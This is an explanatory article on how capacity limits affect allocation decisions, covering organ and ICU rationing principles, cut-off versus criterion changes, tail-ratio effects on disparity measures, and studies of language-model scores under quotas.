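# How scarcity and capacity limits change the allocation decisions of AI models

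## Scarce approvals and the principles for sharing them out

Allocation under scarcity means deciding who gets a good when there is not enough for everyone with a claim to it. Hospitals face this problem with organs and intensive-care beds, universities with places, and employers with job interviews. People can now ask language models to make these decisions, and researchers have begun to test whether a model chooses differently when told there is room for only a few.

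Suppose ten patients have a liver disease that will kill them within a year unless a hospital's care programme treats it. Doctors have examined all ten and found them eligible. If the programme has ten places, the hospital only needs to decide whether each patient qualifies, and the answer for Ada does not depend on anything about Ben. If the programme has three places, the hospital must also decide which patients have priority. Examining Ada further will not settle her priority, because it depends on how her claim compares with those of the other nine.

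With ten places, the hospital can make *separate judgments*, approving or refusing each case without seeing the others. With three, it needs *comparative judgments*, in which it chooses between cases or ranks them. A *forced choice* is a comparative judgment in which the decision-maker must pick one option and cannot declare a tie. A *capacity limit* is a fixed number or share of cases that the decision-maker can approve. It is a *binding limit* only if it is smaller than the number that would otherwise be approved. Three places for ten eligible patients is a binding limit, but ten places would not be, and neither would three if only two patients qualified. *Scarcity framing* is wording that stresses shortage, whether or not a binding limit exists. For example, a letter about "extremely scarce places" uses scarcity framing even if all ten places are empty.

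In organ transplantation, a hospital decides whether to put a patient on the waiting list, and a national system ranks the people listed. Primc (2026), in *Beyond generic principles*, describes listing as centred on the individual patient and allocation as a matter of distributive justice, since "every organ given to one patient is an organ unavailable to another". Organs are scarce in the United States. ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026) reports about 100,000 people on the waiting list at any given time, most of them in need of a kidney, and just over 49,000 transplants of all organs in the previous year. These figures don't imply that half of those waiting get an organ, because the first counts people waiting at one time and the second counts transplants over a whole year. The division between listing and allocation is less tidy in practice, because hospitals differ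 in whom they will list, and a patient refused by one may get a transplant through another.

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text a user gives it, called the prompt. A prompt can convey scarcity by stating a number ("three places are left"), giving an acceptance rate, presenting a rival candidate, or using a word such as "scarce". Each prompt in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) presents a rival by describing two eligible patients and a single kidney.

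These methods give a model different information. An acceptance rate of 30 per cent indicates how strict to be, but a model that sees one patient at a time has no information about the other applicants. Including a rival in the same prompt supplies that information and forces a comparison, but it may also introduce a *position effect*, a tendency to favour an option because of where it appears in the prompt. The word "scarce" sets no limit, so if a model's *approval rate*, the share of cases it approves, falls when the word is added, the framing caused the drop.

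### Principles for choosing among eligible people

An *allocation principle* is a rule for who should receive a scarce good. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) grouped eight such principles under four aims: treating people equally, favouring the worst off, maximising total benefit, and promoting or rewarding social usefulness. They called a principle insufficient if it leaves out something that matters, and flawed if it counts something that should not matter. An insufficient principle can still be useful as part of a rule that combines several principles, but including a flawed principle makes the combined rule flawed too.

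The principles lead to different choices once the ten patients differ. In the invented figures below, nobody survives without a place, and "life-years" means the chance that treatment works multiplied by the years it would add.

| Patient | Age | Weeks waiting | Months left if untreated | Chance treatment works | Years added if it works | Expected life-years | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
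| Ada | 17 | 5 | 12 | 30% | 40 | 12.0 | |
| Ben | 24 | 9 | 10 | 40% | 45 | 18.0 | |
| Cora | 29 | 3 | 9 | 60% | 40 | 24.0 | |
| Dev | 35 | 14 | 8 | 70% | 35 | 24.5 | Illness due to heavy drinking |
| Ella | 41 | 20 | 11 | 75% | 30 | 22.5 | Only nurse trained to run the programme |
| Finn | 52 | 26 | 7 | 90% | 15 | 13.5 | Once gave a kidney to a stranger |
| Gus | 58 | 40 | 6 | 85% | 12 | 10.2 | Illness due to heavy drinking |
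| Hana | 63 | 11 | 2 | 50% | 10 | 5.0 | |
| Ivo | 70 | 35 | 1 | 20% | 6 | 1.2 | |
| Jude | 76 | 30 | 3 | 95% | 5 | 4.8 | |

Nobody can use a third of a place, so equal treatment has to mean equal chances rather than equal shares. A *lottery* gives each patient a three-in-ten chance. It is quick, hard to corrupt and needs almost no information, but it ignores differences that seem to matter a great deal. Persad and colleagues object to drawing lots between someone who stands to gain 40 years and someone who stands to gain four months. *First come, first served* gives the places to Gus, Ivo and Jude. Its defenders regard arrival as a kind of natural lottery. Persad and colleagues class the principle as flawed because, in practice, it favours people who hear about a treatment early, travel easily and can wait without losing work or needing childcare.

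Two principles favour the worst off. *Sickest first* looks at a patient's present condition and selects Ivo, Hana and Jude. The obvious objection is that Ivo has only a one in five chance of benefiting. Persad and colleagues object instead that when a shortage lasts, how ill someone is today is arbitrary. Ada will be as close to death in eleven months as Ivo is now, and if places are still short then, treating Ivo first may deny her treatment rather than just delay it. They reject the principle outright, though many would not go that far. Keßler and Krumpal (2025), in *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, connect *sickest first* with the Hippocratic oath and human dignity. *Youngest first* looks at the whole life and selects Ada, Ben and Cora because they have had the least life so far. Applied strictly, it would put infants ahead of everyone else, and it ignores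 prognosis.

Maximising benefit also comes in two forms. *Saving the most lives* favours Jude, Finn and Gus, whose treatment is most likely to work, and ignores how long they have lived or how much longer they will live. *Saving the most life-years* favours Dev, Cora and Ella. The objection to it is that it ignores how the years are distributed. The total can be the same whether a few people receive many years or many people receive a few, and whether the years go to someone who has lived 20 years or someone who has lived 70. The two forms can conflict. Persad and colleagues ask whether to save one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years or three 70-year-olds who would live another ten years each. Saving the most lives means choosing the three 70-year-olds, but saving the most life-years means choosing the 20-year-old, who would gain 60 years compared with their combined 30.

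Principles based on social usefulness give priority to particular people but offer no way to choose among the rest. *Instrumental value* is about future benefit, so Ella gets a place to let the programme go on treating others, while *reciprocity* rewards past conduct, so Finn gets one for his earlier sacrifice. Instrumental value is open to abuse by whoever decides which people count as useful. In the 1960s, a Seattle committee that rationed dialysis favoured parents and churchgoers. Reciprocity can't be justified on the grounds that the place will help save others, and both principles may require intrusive inquiries into people's lives.

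Another principle is *desert*, which takes into account patients' responsibility for their own illness. Under it, Dev and Gus rank behind the other eight. Persad and colleagues do not list desert separately. They place priority for people who have lived healthily under reciprocity, and priority for people who promise to do so under instrumental value. Their objection to the necessary investigations is especially strong here, since somebody must establish both how much a patient drank and how much of the disease the drinking caused.

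In the table below, the rules based on usefulness, reciprocity and desert use waiting time to fill whatever places they leave open.

| Principle | Who gets the three places | Expected survivors | Expected life-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Any three (average) | 1.8 | 41 |
| First come, first served | Gus, Ivo, Jude | 2.0 | 16 |
| Sickest first | Ivo, Hana, Jude | 1.7 | 11 |
| Youngest first | Ada, Ben, Cora | 1.3 | 54 |
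| Most lives | Jude, Finn, Gus | 2.7 | 28 |
| Most life-years | Dev, Cora, Ella | 2.1 | 71 |
| Instrumental value | Ella, Gus, Ivo | 1.8 | 34 |
| Reciprocity | Finn, Gus, Ivo | 2.0 | 25 |
| Desert | Ivo, Jude, Finn | 2.1 | 19 |

The eight fixed lists all differ, and each of the ten patients appears on at least one of them. The medical facts don't determine which list to use. Persad and colleagues make this point more generally in response to people who say that "medical need" can settle allocation. They argue that clinical facts determine a patient's prognosis, but somebody still has to decide how much that prognosis should count.

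The same table can also be used in reverse, to infer principles from choices. A *revealed principle* is the allocation principle that best describes a model's choices, whatever reasons its output gives. It is hard to identify because one choice often fits several principles. Someone who prefers a 25-year-old to a 75-year-old may be favouring the person who has had less life, or may want to save more future years. Persad and colleagues classify youngest first under priority to the worst off, while Keßler and Krumpal define it by the years a patient has left and classify it under maximum benefit. In Keßler and Krumpal's survey, where two patients need one ventilator, the chance of survival represents both sickest first and best prognosis, so the two are opposites by construction. Dickerson and colleagues describe patients by their drinks per day before diagnosis, and a preference for the lighter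 drinker might express desert or a guess about how long the new kidney will last. Only cases where the principles favour different people can show which one best describes the choices, and Ada's poor prognosis creates such a case for youth and life-years.

### How the US kidney rules mix principles

Persad and colleagues conclude that no single principle is enough, and working allocation systems support this conclusion. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network sets the US rules for kidneys from deceased donors. The current version of Policy 8 in OPTN (2024) took effect on 31 October 2024. *Policies*, the list of amendments kept by HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, shows no change to it up to 13 November 2025.

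The procedure starts by giving each kidney a score from 0 to 100 per cent, based on facts such as the donor's age, weight and medical history. A low score means that the kidney should last longer. The score determines which of four priority lists applies. Each list ranks classes of patients, and nobody in a lower class gets an offer until the classes above have had theirs. The list for the best fifth of kidneys has 43 classes. The first four contain patients whose immune systems are incompatible with practically every donor. The next classes are for patients registered within 250 nautical miles of the donor hospital. People who have themselves donated an organ while alive come first, followed by people who joined the list before they were 18, and then the medically urgent, meaning patients who have run out of ordinary ways to receive dialysis.

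Points settle most of the order within a class, although in the top classes any medically urgent patients go first. Patients earn one point for each year of waiting, and past living donors get four. A patient incompatible with 98 per cent of donors gets 24.4 points, and one in the 100 per cent band gets 202.1, equivalent to more than 200 years of waiting. These large awards compensate patients for whom a suitable kidney hardly ever appears, and are best understood as an attempt to equalise chances rather than to reward need or merit.

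A second score estimates how long an adult will survive after a transplant, based on age, years on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier organ transplant. Under the published formula, a 40-year-old with diabetes and a 60-year-old without it score almost the same (1.98 and 1.99) if both have had two years of dialysis and no earlier transplant. Adults in the best fifth on this score have priority over other adults for the best fifth of kidneys, but rank below the special classes already described. AST (2014), a question-and-answer sheet from a transplant society, reports that simulations of this matching showed a substantial gain in life-years from the existing supply while waiting time still counted. The survival score is not used to allocate the other four-fifths of kidneys.

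The rules therefore serve nearly every aim in the classification: first come, first served (through waiting points), sickest first (the urgent class), youngest first (priority for children), life-years (the survival score) and reciprocity (priority for donors). Patients get no priority for their occupation or dependants, and neither score depends on whether they caused their own illness. The rules don't use a lottery either; the date of registration breaks any remaining ties.

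The details also address some of the criticism that Persad and colleagues made of the earlier system in 2009, when waiting time dominated and prognosis counted for little. An adult's waiting time now runs from the start of dialysis even if registration came later, which reduces the advantage of people who get onto a list quickly. Some advantage remains, because a patient who registers before needing dialysis, with poor enough kidney function, begins accruing waiting time sooner. Persad and colleagues also complained that well-off patients joined several lists at once, and ABC News still presents listing at two hospitals as something patients do to improve their chances.

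Organs do not always go to people in the order the policy sets. According to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026), the agency reviewed the practice of allocating organs out of sequence and told the network to pause work on "continuous distribution", a plan to replace the ordered classes with one overall score. A draft procedure for hard-to-place kidneys was still under review in January 2026.

### A stricter cut-off or a different order

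Suppose the hospital with the care programme ranks its patients by expected life-years, in the order Dev, Cora, Ella, Ben, Finn, Ada, Gus, Hana, Jude, Ivo. With six places it treats everyone down to Ada. With three it treats only Dev, Cora and Ella, and the lack of room fully explains why Ben, Finn and Ada lose their places. This is a *cut-off change*, in which the hospital approves fewer cases but their order of priority stays the same. In the simplest mathematical treatment, a binding limit has no other effect.

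If the hospital instead responds to the loss of three places by treating Ivo, Hana and Jude, it has made a *criterion change*, meaning it has changed the features that decide priority or their weights. Lack of room explains why only three people get in but not why Ivo has moved from last to first, so the hospital owes Dev a separate reason.

Such reasons can exist. Persad and colleagues would allow instrumental value only in some public health emergencies, and they grant that sickest first makes some sense if the shortage is temporary, because the patients passed over can be treated later. The US kidney rules also vary their criteria, using the survival score for the best kidneys but not for the rest. In each case the justification is a fact about the emergency, the length of the shortage or the quality of the organ, not just the number of places.

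The two changes can look the same from the outside. An approval rate that falls from 60 to 30 per cent is consistent with either, and approvals with ten places give no information about priority because everybody gets in. If a patient gets one of three places but did not get one of six, the order must have changed, assuming the same applicants and consistent decisions. But the order can also change without any such patient. If the hospital had switched to youngest first when it lost the three places, it would have treated Ada, Ben and Cora, who were all already among the six. The list of approvals would look as if the hospital had only cut places, and only a direct comparison of Ada with Dev would show that it was now deciding on different grounds.

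## What a capacity limit should change in theory and simulation

If a decision-maker wants the greatest total benefit, a capacity limit calls for a cut-off change and gives no reason for a criterion change. The argument is short. Give each case i a score sᵢ, such as a patient's expected life-years, and let t be the lowest score at which approval is worth its cost in side effects, money or staff time. Each approval then adds sᵢ − t to the total. Without a limit, the best policy is:

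approve case i if sᵢ ≥ t.

Now suppose there are only k places, and write s₍ₖ₎ for the k-th highest score among the applicants. The best policy becomes:

approve case i if sᵢ ≥ the larger of t and s₍ₖ₎.

This is because swapping an approved applicant for a rejected one with a higher score raises the total without using an extra place. The best list therefore starts at the top score and works down until the places run out or the scores fall below t, since giving a spare place to someone below t would lower the total. If several applicants tie for the last place, a lottery can decide, because the total is the same whoever gets it.

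In the hospital's care programme, suppose approving a patient is worthwhile at 10 or more expected life-years. Seven of the ten patients qualify: Dev, Cora, Ella, Ben, Finn, Ada and Gus. With eight places, the eighth-highest score is Hana's 5.0. This is below 10, so the cut-off stays at 10, the same seven get in and one place stays empty. With three places, the third-highest score is Ella's 22.5, so the cut-off rises to 22.5 and only Dev, Cora and Ella get in.

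A capacity limit should change nothing if there are enough places for everyone who would qualify without it, however strongly a letter or a prompt stresses the limit. If there are too few places, the limit should raise the cut-off for getting one without changing how patients are ranked. Whether a particular patient should get a place then also depends on who else has applied. For example, Finn ranks fifth, so he misses out when there are three places. If any two of the four patients above him go elsewhere, he gets in, although nothing about him has changed.

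A separate judgment cannot take that into account. *Optimal regimes with limited resources* (Sarvet, Laurendeau and Stensrud, 2024) criticises much of the statistical work on scarce treatments for seeking rules that are applied to one patient at a time, whereas a hospital short of ventilators compares the patients it has. The paper also points out that the only such rules certain to respect a limit on average in every possible population are those that ignore the patient's features and give everyone the same small chance of treatment.

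A fixed cut-off fits a capacity limit better as the pool grows. Suppose a doctor knows that 30 per cent of patients score above some cut-off and approves each patient who does. With ten patients and three places, the doctor will approve exactly three only 27 per cent of the time. The doctor will approve too many in 35 per cent of pools and leave at least one place unused in 38 per cent. With 1,000 patients and 300 places, the number of approvals will usually fall between about 270 and 330. Sarvet and colleagues prove that in very large pools the best comparative rule becomes a fixed cut-off. But the doctor has to know how scores are distributed to find that cut-off. In some experiments, a model sees only one patient and a stated acceptance rate, so it has to guess where the cut-off lies.

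A ranking is also only as useful as the scores behind it. *Estimation and Evaluation of the Resource-Constrained Optimal Dynamic Treatment Rule* (Montoya, Geng and colleagues, 2025) applied the cut-off rule to a trial in Kenya in which 1,189 people starting HIV treatment received either ordinary counselling or 400 shillings for coming to the clinic on time. The payments raised by 9.9 percentage points the share of people who stayed in care for a year and had the virus under control at the end of it. The estimated benefit was positive for everyone, so without a limit the rule was to pay everyone.

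The estimates depended on three yes-or-no facts: whether a person walked more than five kilometres to the clinic, whether they were self-employed, and whether they worked for wages. People therefore fell into eight groups, with estimated benefits ranging from 7 to 25 points. If there is enough money for 90 per cent of people, it covers everyone in the seven groups with the larger benefits, who make up 78.3 per cent of people. The rest of the money has to go by lottery to the group with the smallest benefit, whose members each have about a 54 per cent chance.

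Montoya and colleagues then could not show that this ranking did better than handing out the same number of payments at random. Each extra tenth of the population that received payments added about one point to the success rate, roughly what random payments would have achieved. The trial may have been too small to detect a modest advantage. Still, the fact that a shortage forces somebody to choose doesn't mean the available scores are good enough to guide the choice.

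### Equal chances and priority to the worst off

The benchmark changes if the aim is not the highest total. In an equal-chance lottery, halving the places halves everyone's chance, and there is no ranking of candidates to preserve. If age or occupation starts to predict who gets in when places run short, and the pattern is too strong to be luck, the decision-maker is no longer giving everyone an equal chance.

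Priority to the worst off does involve an order, and the derivation still works if a measure of how badly off people are replaces the benefit score. Approvals are harder to interpret when eligibility and priority depend on different facts. Suppose the hospital requires 10 expected life-years for eligibility but gives places to the sickest eligible patients first. With seven places, all seven eligible patients get in, however long each has left. With three, the places go to Gus, Finn and Dev, who have the fewest months to live. To an observer who sees only the approvals, the hospital appears to have started favouring sicker patients when it lost places. This is a criterion change only if the hospital adopted the sickest-first rule after losing the places, since otherwise the shortage just brought an existing rule into use. To tell which happened, the observer needs to know how the hospital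 would have ranked the seven patients before the shortage.

One compromise is to add a bonus for disadvantage to an ordinary score. Lee (2025), in *A Mechanism-Based Planning Framework for Equitable and Merit-Preserving University Admissions*, simulated this with the mathematics results of 6,377 Korean students. Lee first admitted the top 10 per cent on raw scores, then gave students from poorer backgrounds a few extra points and admitted anyone whose new total reached the original cut-off. This added between four and nine students, depending on the size of the bonus. Lee created new seats for them, so nobody lost a place. If the number of seats had been fixed, each student admitted because of the bonus would have displaced another.

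### Why nobody's place is safe in a growing pool

A decision about one applicant can depend on the rest of the pool even when the rule does not maximise a total. Dong, Garg and Dean (2026), in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, consider two properties that an admissions office with q places might want in its rule. The first is that it fills the places, accepting everyone if at most q people apply and exactly q if more do. The second is that it never drops an accepted applicant just because more people apply. They prove that no rule can have both properties if more than q people could apply.

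The proof uses two different groups of q applicants. If either group applies alone, the rule accepts all its members because there is room for them. If both groups apply together and nobody may lose a place because of the newcomers, the rule must accept everyone in both groups. But because the groups differ, they contain at least q + 1 people in total, and there are only q places. For example, in a programme with three places, Ada, Ben and Cora would all get in if only they applied, and so would Dev, Ella and Finn, but the programme cannot take all six.

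The proof holds for any ranking criterion, including need, benefit and lottery number. It also shows that a model can accept a patient in a pool of ten and refuse the same patient in a pool of twenty without changing its criterion. To detect a change of criterion, a researcher has to keep the pool the same or allow for the difference.

Dong and colleagues define the *instability* of a selection rule as the number of existing decisions that one new applicant can change. With a single ranked list, instability is one, because a strong newcomer displaces whoever held the last place. Rules that depend on the make-up of the whole group can be much less stable. For example, suppose a music director wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists but has run out of cellists and filled the remaining places with bassists. If one more cellist applies, the director accepts the cellist and a violinist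 who was previously turned down, and drops two bassists, which changes the decisions for three existing applicants. For rules that always fill q places, instability is at least one and can be as high as 2q.

Rules also differ in how many students are at risk of losing their place to a newcomer. If a school ranks everyone by average grade, a stronger newcomer always displaces the admitted student with the lowest average. If the school instead fills half its places by English marks and half by mathematics marks, a newcomer may displace either of two students, depending on the newcomer's stronger subject. Dong and colleagues call the number of students at risk the rule's *variability*.

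These ideas suggest a way to test whether a change in the cut-off fully explains a change in decisions. When applicants are ranked on a single list for a fixed number of places, adding an applicant who is rejected does not affect anyone else. Under some other rules, a losing entrant can change the result. Dong and colleagues give the example of the 1912 US presidential election. If Taft would have beaten Wilson in a two-man race, as they suppose, then Roosevelt's entry made Wilson the winner even though Roosevelt lost. If a decision-maker rejects a newcomer and also changes its decisions about other applicants, a moving cut-off cannot explain those changes, although inconsistency might.

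Dong and colleagues tested the practical effect of this with records from 199 New York City high-school programmes. They used software to apply the programmes' published admission rules to the real applicants from 2021 and 2022, with more than 100,000 applications in each year, so the rules stayed the same while the applicants changed. For each programme they trained a simple statistical model on the 2021 decisions, then tested it on pools in which 2022 applicants gradually replaced those from 2021.

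Accuracy stayed roughly constant under invented rules without a capacity limit but fell under rules with one. It fell even for students whose 2021 results the model had learned from, because new rivals had changed the correct answer for those students. The drop was slight for programmes with one ranked list and larger for those with several, such as programmes that reserved places for students with low, middle and high grades. The statistical models filled the right number of places, because they ranked the students and took the top q. But a method that scores people one at a time and then takes the highest scores can reproduce only a single ranked list, even when the scores come from a language model.

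### Small differences at the top of a distribution

A single ranked list can still produce results that look like a change of criterion. Suppose two groups of equal size, A and B, each have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0.1 in A and −0.1 in B, a difference small enough that a random member of B outscores a random member of A about 44 per cent of the time. The decision-maker ignores group membership and approves everyone above a cut-off.

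| Share approved overall | Cut-off | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap in percentage points | Approval rate in A ÷ rate in B | Refusal rate in B ÷ rate in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 54.0% | 46.0% | 8.0 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 10% | 1.29 | 11.7% | 8.3% | 3.5 | 1.42 | 1.04 |
| 1% | 2.34 | 1.26% | 0.74% | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.01 |

As places become scarcer, group A's relative advantage in approvals grows from 17 per cent to about 70 per cent, even though the order of priority is the same in every row. This happens because of the shape of the bell curve. For every member of B with a score of x, there are e^(0.2x) members of A, which is 1 at a score of 0 and 1.6 at a score of 2.34. A higher cut-off leaves only the scores where the ratio of A to B is highest.

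The other columns move in the opposite direction. The gap in percentage points shrinks because both approval rates approach zero, and the refusal rates converge because almost everyone is refused. One researcher could therefore report that scarcity worsens the disparity and another that it reduces it, using the same decisions. The difference between the two groups' distances from their average to the cut-off, in standard deviations, stays constant. In the last row the cut-off is 2.24 above A's average and 2.44 above B's, a difference of 0.2, as in the other rows. If the scores are roughly normal and equally spread out in both groups, researchers can calculate these distances from the approval rates alone and check whether a change in the cut-off is enough to explain a widening ratio.

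The ratio matters because regulators use it. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) contains a "four-fifths rule" for hiring, under which a selection rate for one group below 80 per cent of another's can count as evidence of adverse impact. Raghavan and Kim (2026) give the example of a selection process that awards a benefit to 67 per cent of Black applicants and 90 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 74 per cent. They also note that computer scientists have adopted the rule as a fairness test for algorithms. The official guidance may not last, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines.

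In the example above, B's approval rate is 85 per cent of A's when half of applicants get in, 70 per cent when a tenth do and 59 per cent when a hundredth do. The same scores therefore pass the four-fifths test at the first rate but fail it at the other two. Sackett, De Corte and Lievens (2009), in *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off*, tabulated this effect for employers. They fixed the majority group's approval rate instead of the overall rate and, for the same difference in averages, obtained ratios of 84, 69 and 60 per cent.

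An audit at one cut-off can therefore miss a disparity at another. New York City's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* defines a group's "scoring rate" as the share of its members who score above the sample median, which amounts to a 50 per cent cut-off. An employer that interviews only the top 1 per cent could have a ratio of 85 per cent on that measure but 59 per cent for interview invitations.

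Chance adds to the difficulty when pools are small, so a single round of selection is weak evidence. Sackett and colleagues consider an employer that hires 30 of 300 applicants, 60 of whom belong to a minority. Even if the two groups have the same distribution of scores, the ratio will fall below 80 per cent in 24 per cent of pools. If their average scores differ by 0.2, it will do so in 53 per cent.

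How much the ratio grows also depends on the shape of the distribution. *Extreme Tail Ratios and Overrepresentation among Subpopulations with Normal Distributions* (Hill and Fox, 2022) proves that for two normal distributions with the same spread and different averages, the ratio grows without bound as the cut-off rises. It also shows that this need not happen with other shapes. For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the ratio levels off. If the scores in the example followed Laplace distributions with the same averages and standard deviations, the ratio would be 1.30 with half approved and 1.33 with a tenth or a hundredth approved.

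Hill and Fox prove that when two normal distributions have unequal spreads, the wider one has the larger share above any sufficiently high cut-off, whatever the averages are. Suppose group B keeps its lower average but its standard deviation is 1.2 instead of 1. Group A then has the higher approval rate when places are plentiful, the two rates are equal at about 16 per cent, and B has the higher rate at any stricter cut-off. A capacity limit can thus reverse which group does better without changing the order of individual applicants, so a researcher has to check how the same individuals rank before concluding that the criterion has changed.

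### Quotas applied to language models' scores

*Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2024) examined what happens when an employer or a school approves only the candidates a language model scores highest. The study used ten open-weight models with between 1.1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The models judged each candidate separately and had no information about a quota. The researchers applied the quotas afterwards, so tightening a quota could move the cut-off but could not change the scores.

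In one task, the models screened CVs for four jobs: software engineer, personnel specialist, financial analyst and retail worker. An older model, GPT-3.5, wrote six CVs for each job, with high, medium or low chances of success. The researchers added names typical of white, Black, Asian or Hispanic women or men, which made eight groups. They asked each model whether the candidate was a good fit and used the probability of the answer "yes" as the score. They then drew 1,800 pools of eight candidates, one from each group, and gave between one and five places in each pool to the highest scorers.

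In the other task, the models graded student essays from 1 to 5. Native English speakers and English learners from ten Asian countries and territories wrote the essays, which were about part-time jobs for students and a smoking ban in restaurants. The researchers drew 1,200 pools of ten essays and again selected up to five from each.

Cyberey and colleagues tested whether common measures of bias, calculated from the scores, predict which groups lose out in the selection. They measured the actual outcome with two gaps. The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between two groups' selection rates, and the *equal opportunity gap* is the same difference among qualified candidates only. They compared other groups with white men for the CVs and with native speakers for the essays. The table gives the correlation between each bias measure and the actual gap, where 1 means the two rise together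 in a straight line and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Bias measure | CVs, demographic parity | CVs, equal opportunity | Essays, demographic parity | Essays, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score gap | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

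The average score gap is one group's mean score minus the other's. It was almost useless for CVs, where its correlation with the demographic parity gap stayed between 0.13 and 0.19 whether there was one place or five. The second and third measures compare the whole distributions of scores and did little better on CVs. Ranking the ten models by fairness in CV screening with these three measures often placed a more biased model above a less biased one.

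The *rank-biserial correlation* depends only on the order of the scores. Across all possible pairs of one candidate from group A and one from group B, it is the share in which A's candidate scores higher minus the share in which B's does. It ranges from −1, when B's candidate scores higher in every pair, to 1, when A's does.

Suppose three candidates from A score 0.99, 0.98 and 0.40, and three from B score 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95. Of the nine possible A–B pairs, A wins six, because its top two candidates each beat all three from B, and loses three, because its third candidate loses to all of them. The rank-biserial correlation is 6/9 − 3/9, or about 0.33 in A's favour. The average score is 0.79 for A and 0.96 for B, a gap of 0.17 in B's favour. If there are two places, both go to A.

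A single very low score caused the disagreement. It pulled down A's average but had no effect on who came first and second. The real CV scores were also mostly bunched near the top, with a long tail of low ones. When scores are spread this way, the low ones largely determine the average, while tiny differences near the top determine who gets the places. The essay scores were more symmetrical, which probably explains why the averages worked better there.

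The ten models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than today's, so their particular biases are poor evidence about current systems. But the problem with averages is arithmetic and could arise with scores from any model.

The rank-biserial correlation also has a weakness, because it counts every pair equally although only the top candidates fill a quota. If A's candidates score 0.99, 0.50 and 0.40 and B's are unchanged apart from a top score of 0.98, the correlation is 0.33 in B's favour, but if there is only one place, it goes to A's top candidate. In the example of the two bell curves, the correlation is 0.11 at every cut-off while the ratio of approval rates climbs from 1.17 to 1.7, so it cannot show an employer how uneven the approvals will be under a particular quota. The correlation is useful, though, to a researcher comparing rankings of the same candidates with and without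 a stated limit. A stricter cut-off doesn't change it, so a clear shift means that the order has changed.

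## Field studies and surveys of people deciding under scarcity

The ideal test of whether a shortage changes someone's criteria is to have them rank the same candidates with and without a limit. Doctors can't do this while handling emergencies, so researchers compare the patients a hospital admits when it has room with those it admits when beds are scarce. However, the people who need a bed may also differ between the two periods.

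### Intensive care when beds run short

An intensive care unit (ICU) has a small number of beds with ventilators, constant monitoring and many nurses per patient. A senior doctor usually judges each request separately as it arrives, under a limit that changes from hour to hour. Shortage is common. *Association Among ICU Congestion, ICU Admission Decision, and Patient Outcomes*, a study of 70,133 emergency admissions to 15 Californian hospitals, reports that a third of the patients arrived when the ICU was more than 90 per cent full.

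Singer and colleagues (1983) studied a medical ICU while a nursing shortage cut its capacity from 18 beds to 8. Monthly admissions fell only from 122 to 95, partly because doctors moved patients out sooner. Doctors also admitted fewer patients who mainly needed monitoring. Among people admitted with chest pain, the share who turned out to have had a heart attack rose steadily as the number of beds fell. More heart-attack patients went to other wards, but deaths among them did not increase. The doctors seem to have raised their threshold for admission, mostly cutting the admissions that had helped least.

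Strauss, LoGerfo and colleagues (1986), in *Rationing of intensive care unit services*, found a similar pattern in ordinary fluctuations in bed availability. They recorded how many ICU beds were empty when each of 1,151 patients was admitted and discharged. Patients admitted during a shortage were more severely ill on average, and those discharged during one were sicker and had shorter stays. Neither deaths nor readmissions rose. But the study covered only people who got a bed, so it couldn't show what happened to anyone the unit refused.

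Doctors may admit sicker patients when beds are scarce without having switched to *sickest first*. Suppose intensive care raises the chance of survival from 98 to 99 per cent for a mildly ill patient, from 50 to 80 per cent for a seriously ill one, and from 5 to 10 per cent for one close to death. The gains are 1, 30 and 5 percentage points. A unit with plenty of beds might take all three. As beds run out, a unit that keeps ranking patients by benefit first turns away the mildly ill patient, which makes its average patient sicker, and then the dying one, which makes its average patient less sick.

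There is some evidence that patients in the middle range of illness gain most from admission to intensive care. *Prospective evaluation of patients refused admission to an intensive care unit* covers 624 emergency referrals to a university hospital. Deaths were 24 per cent higher than predicted from patients' condition among the 236 the unit refused, and 7 per cent lower than predicted among the 388 it admitted. The difference was greatest for patients in the middle range of illness. However, doctors chose whom to refuse, so the two groups may have differed in ways the prediction did not account for.

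*Influence of ICU-bed availability on ICU admission decisions* (Robert, Coudroy and colleagues, 2015) compared six French ICUs that usually had a bed available with four that often did not, using about 1,600 referrals over 90 days. The ICUs that were often short of beds admitted fewer of the sickest patients and fewer of the least sick.

| Result of referral | Units with beds | Units short of beds | Difference in percentage points |
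|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 80.1% | 61.6% | −18.5 |
| Refused: no bed | 5.3% | 19.1% | +13.8 |
| Refused: too sick to benefit | 6.3% | 9.0% | +2.7 |
| Refused: too well to benefit | 8.3% | 10.3% | +2.0 |

In the units with beds available, 9.7 per cent of admitted patients had a predicted risk of death below about 2 per cent, and 19.2 per cent had a risk of about 70 per cent or more. In the units without available beds, these shares were 5.8 and 14.8 per cent. Patients at intermediate risk therefore made up a larger share of admissions in the units short of beds, as would happen if a unit ranked patients by benefit and raised its cut-off.

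About three-quarters of the gap in admissions consists of patients whom doctors refused because the unit was full. This is expected because the researchers sorted the units by how often their doctors gave this reason. The remaining quarter consists of patients whom doctors refused as "too well" or "too sick". The difference in "too well" refusals could easily be due to chance. The difference in "too sick" refusals is less likely to be, but some of it may be because patients referred to the units short of beds were four years older on average.

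### When a shortage looks like a medical judgment

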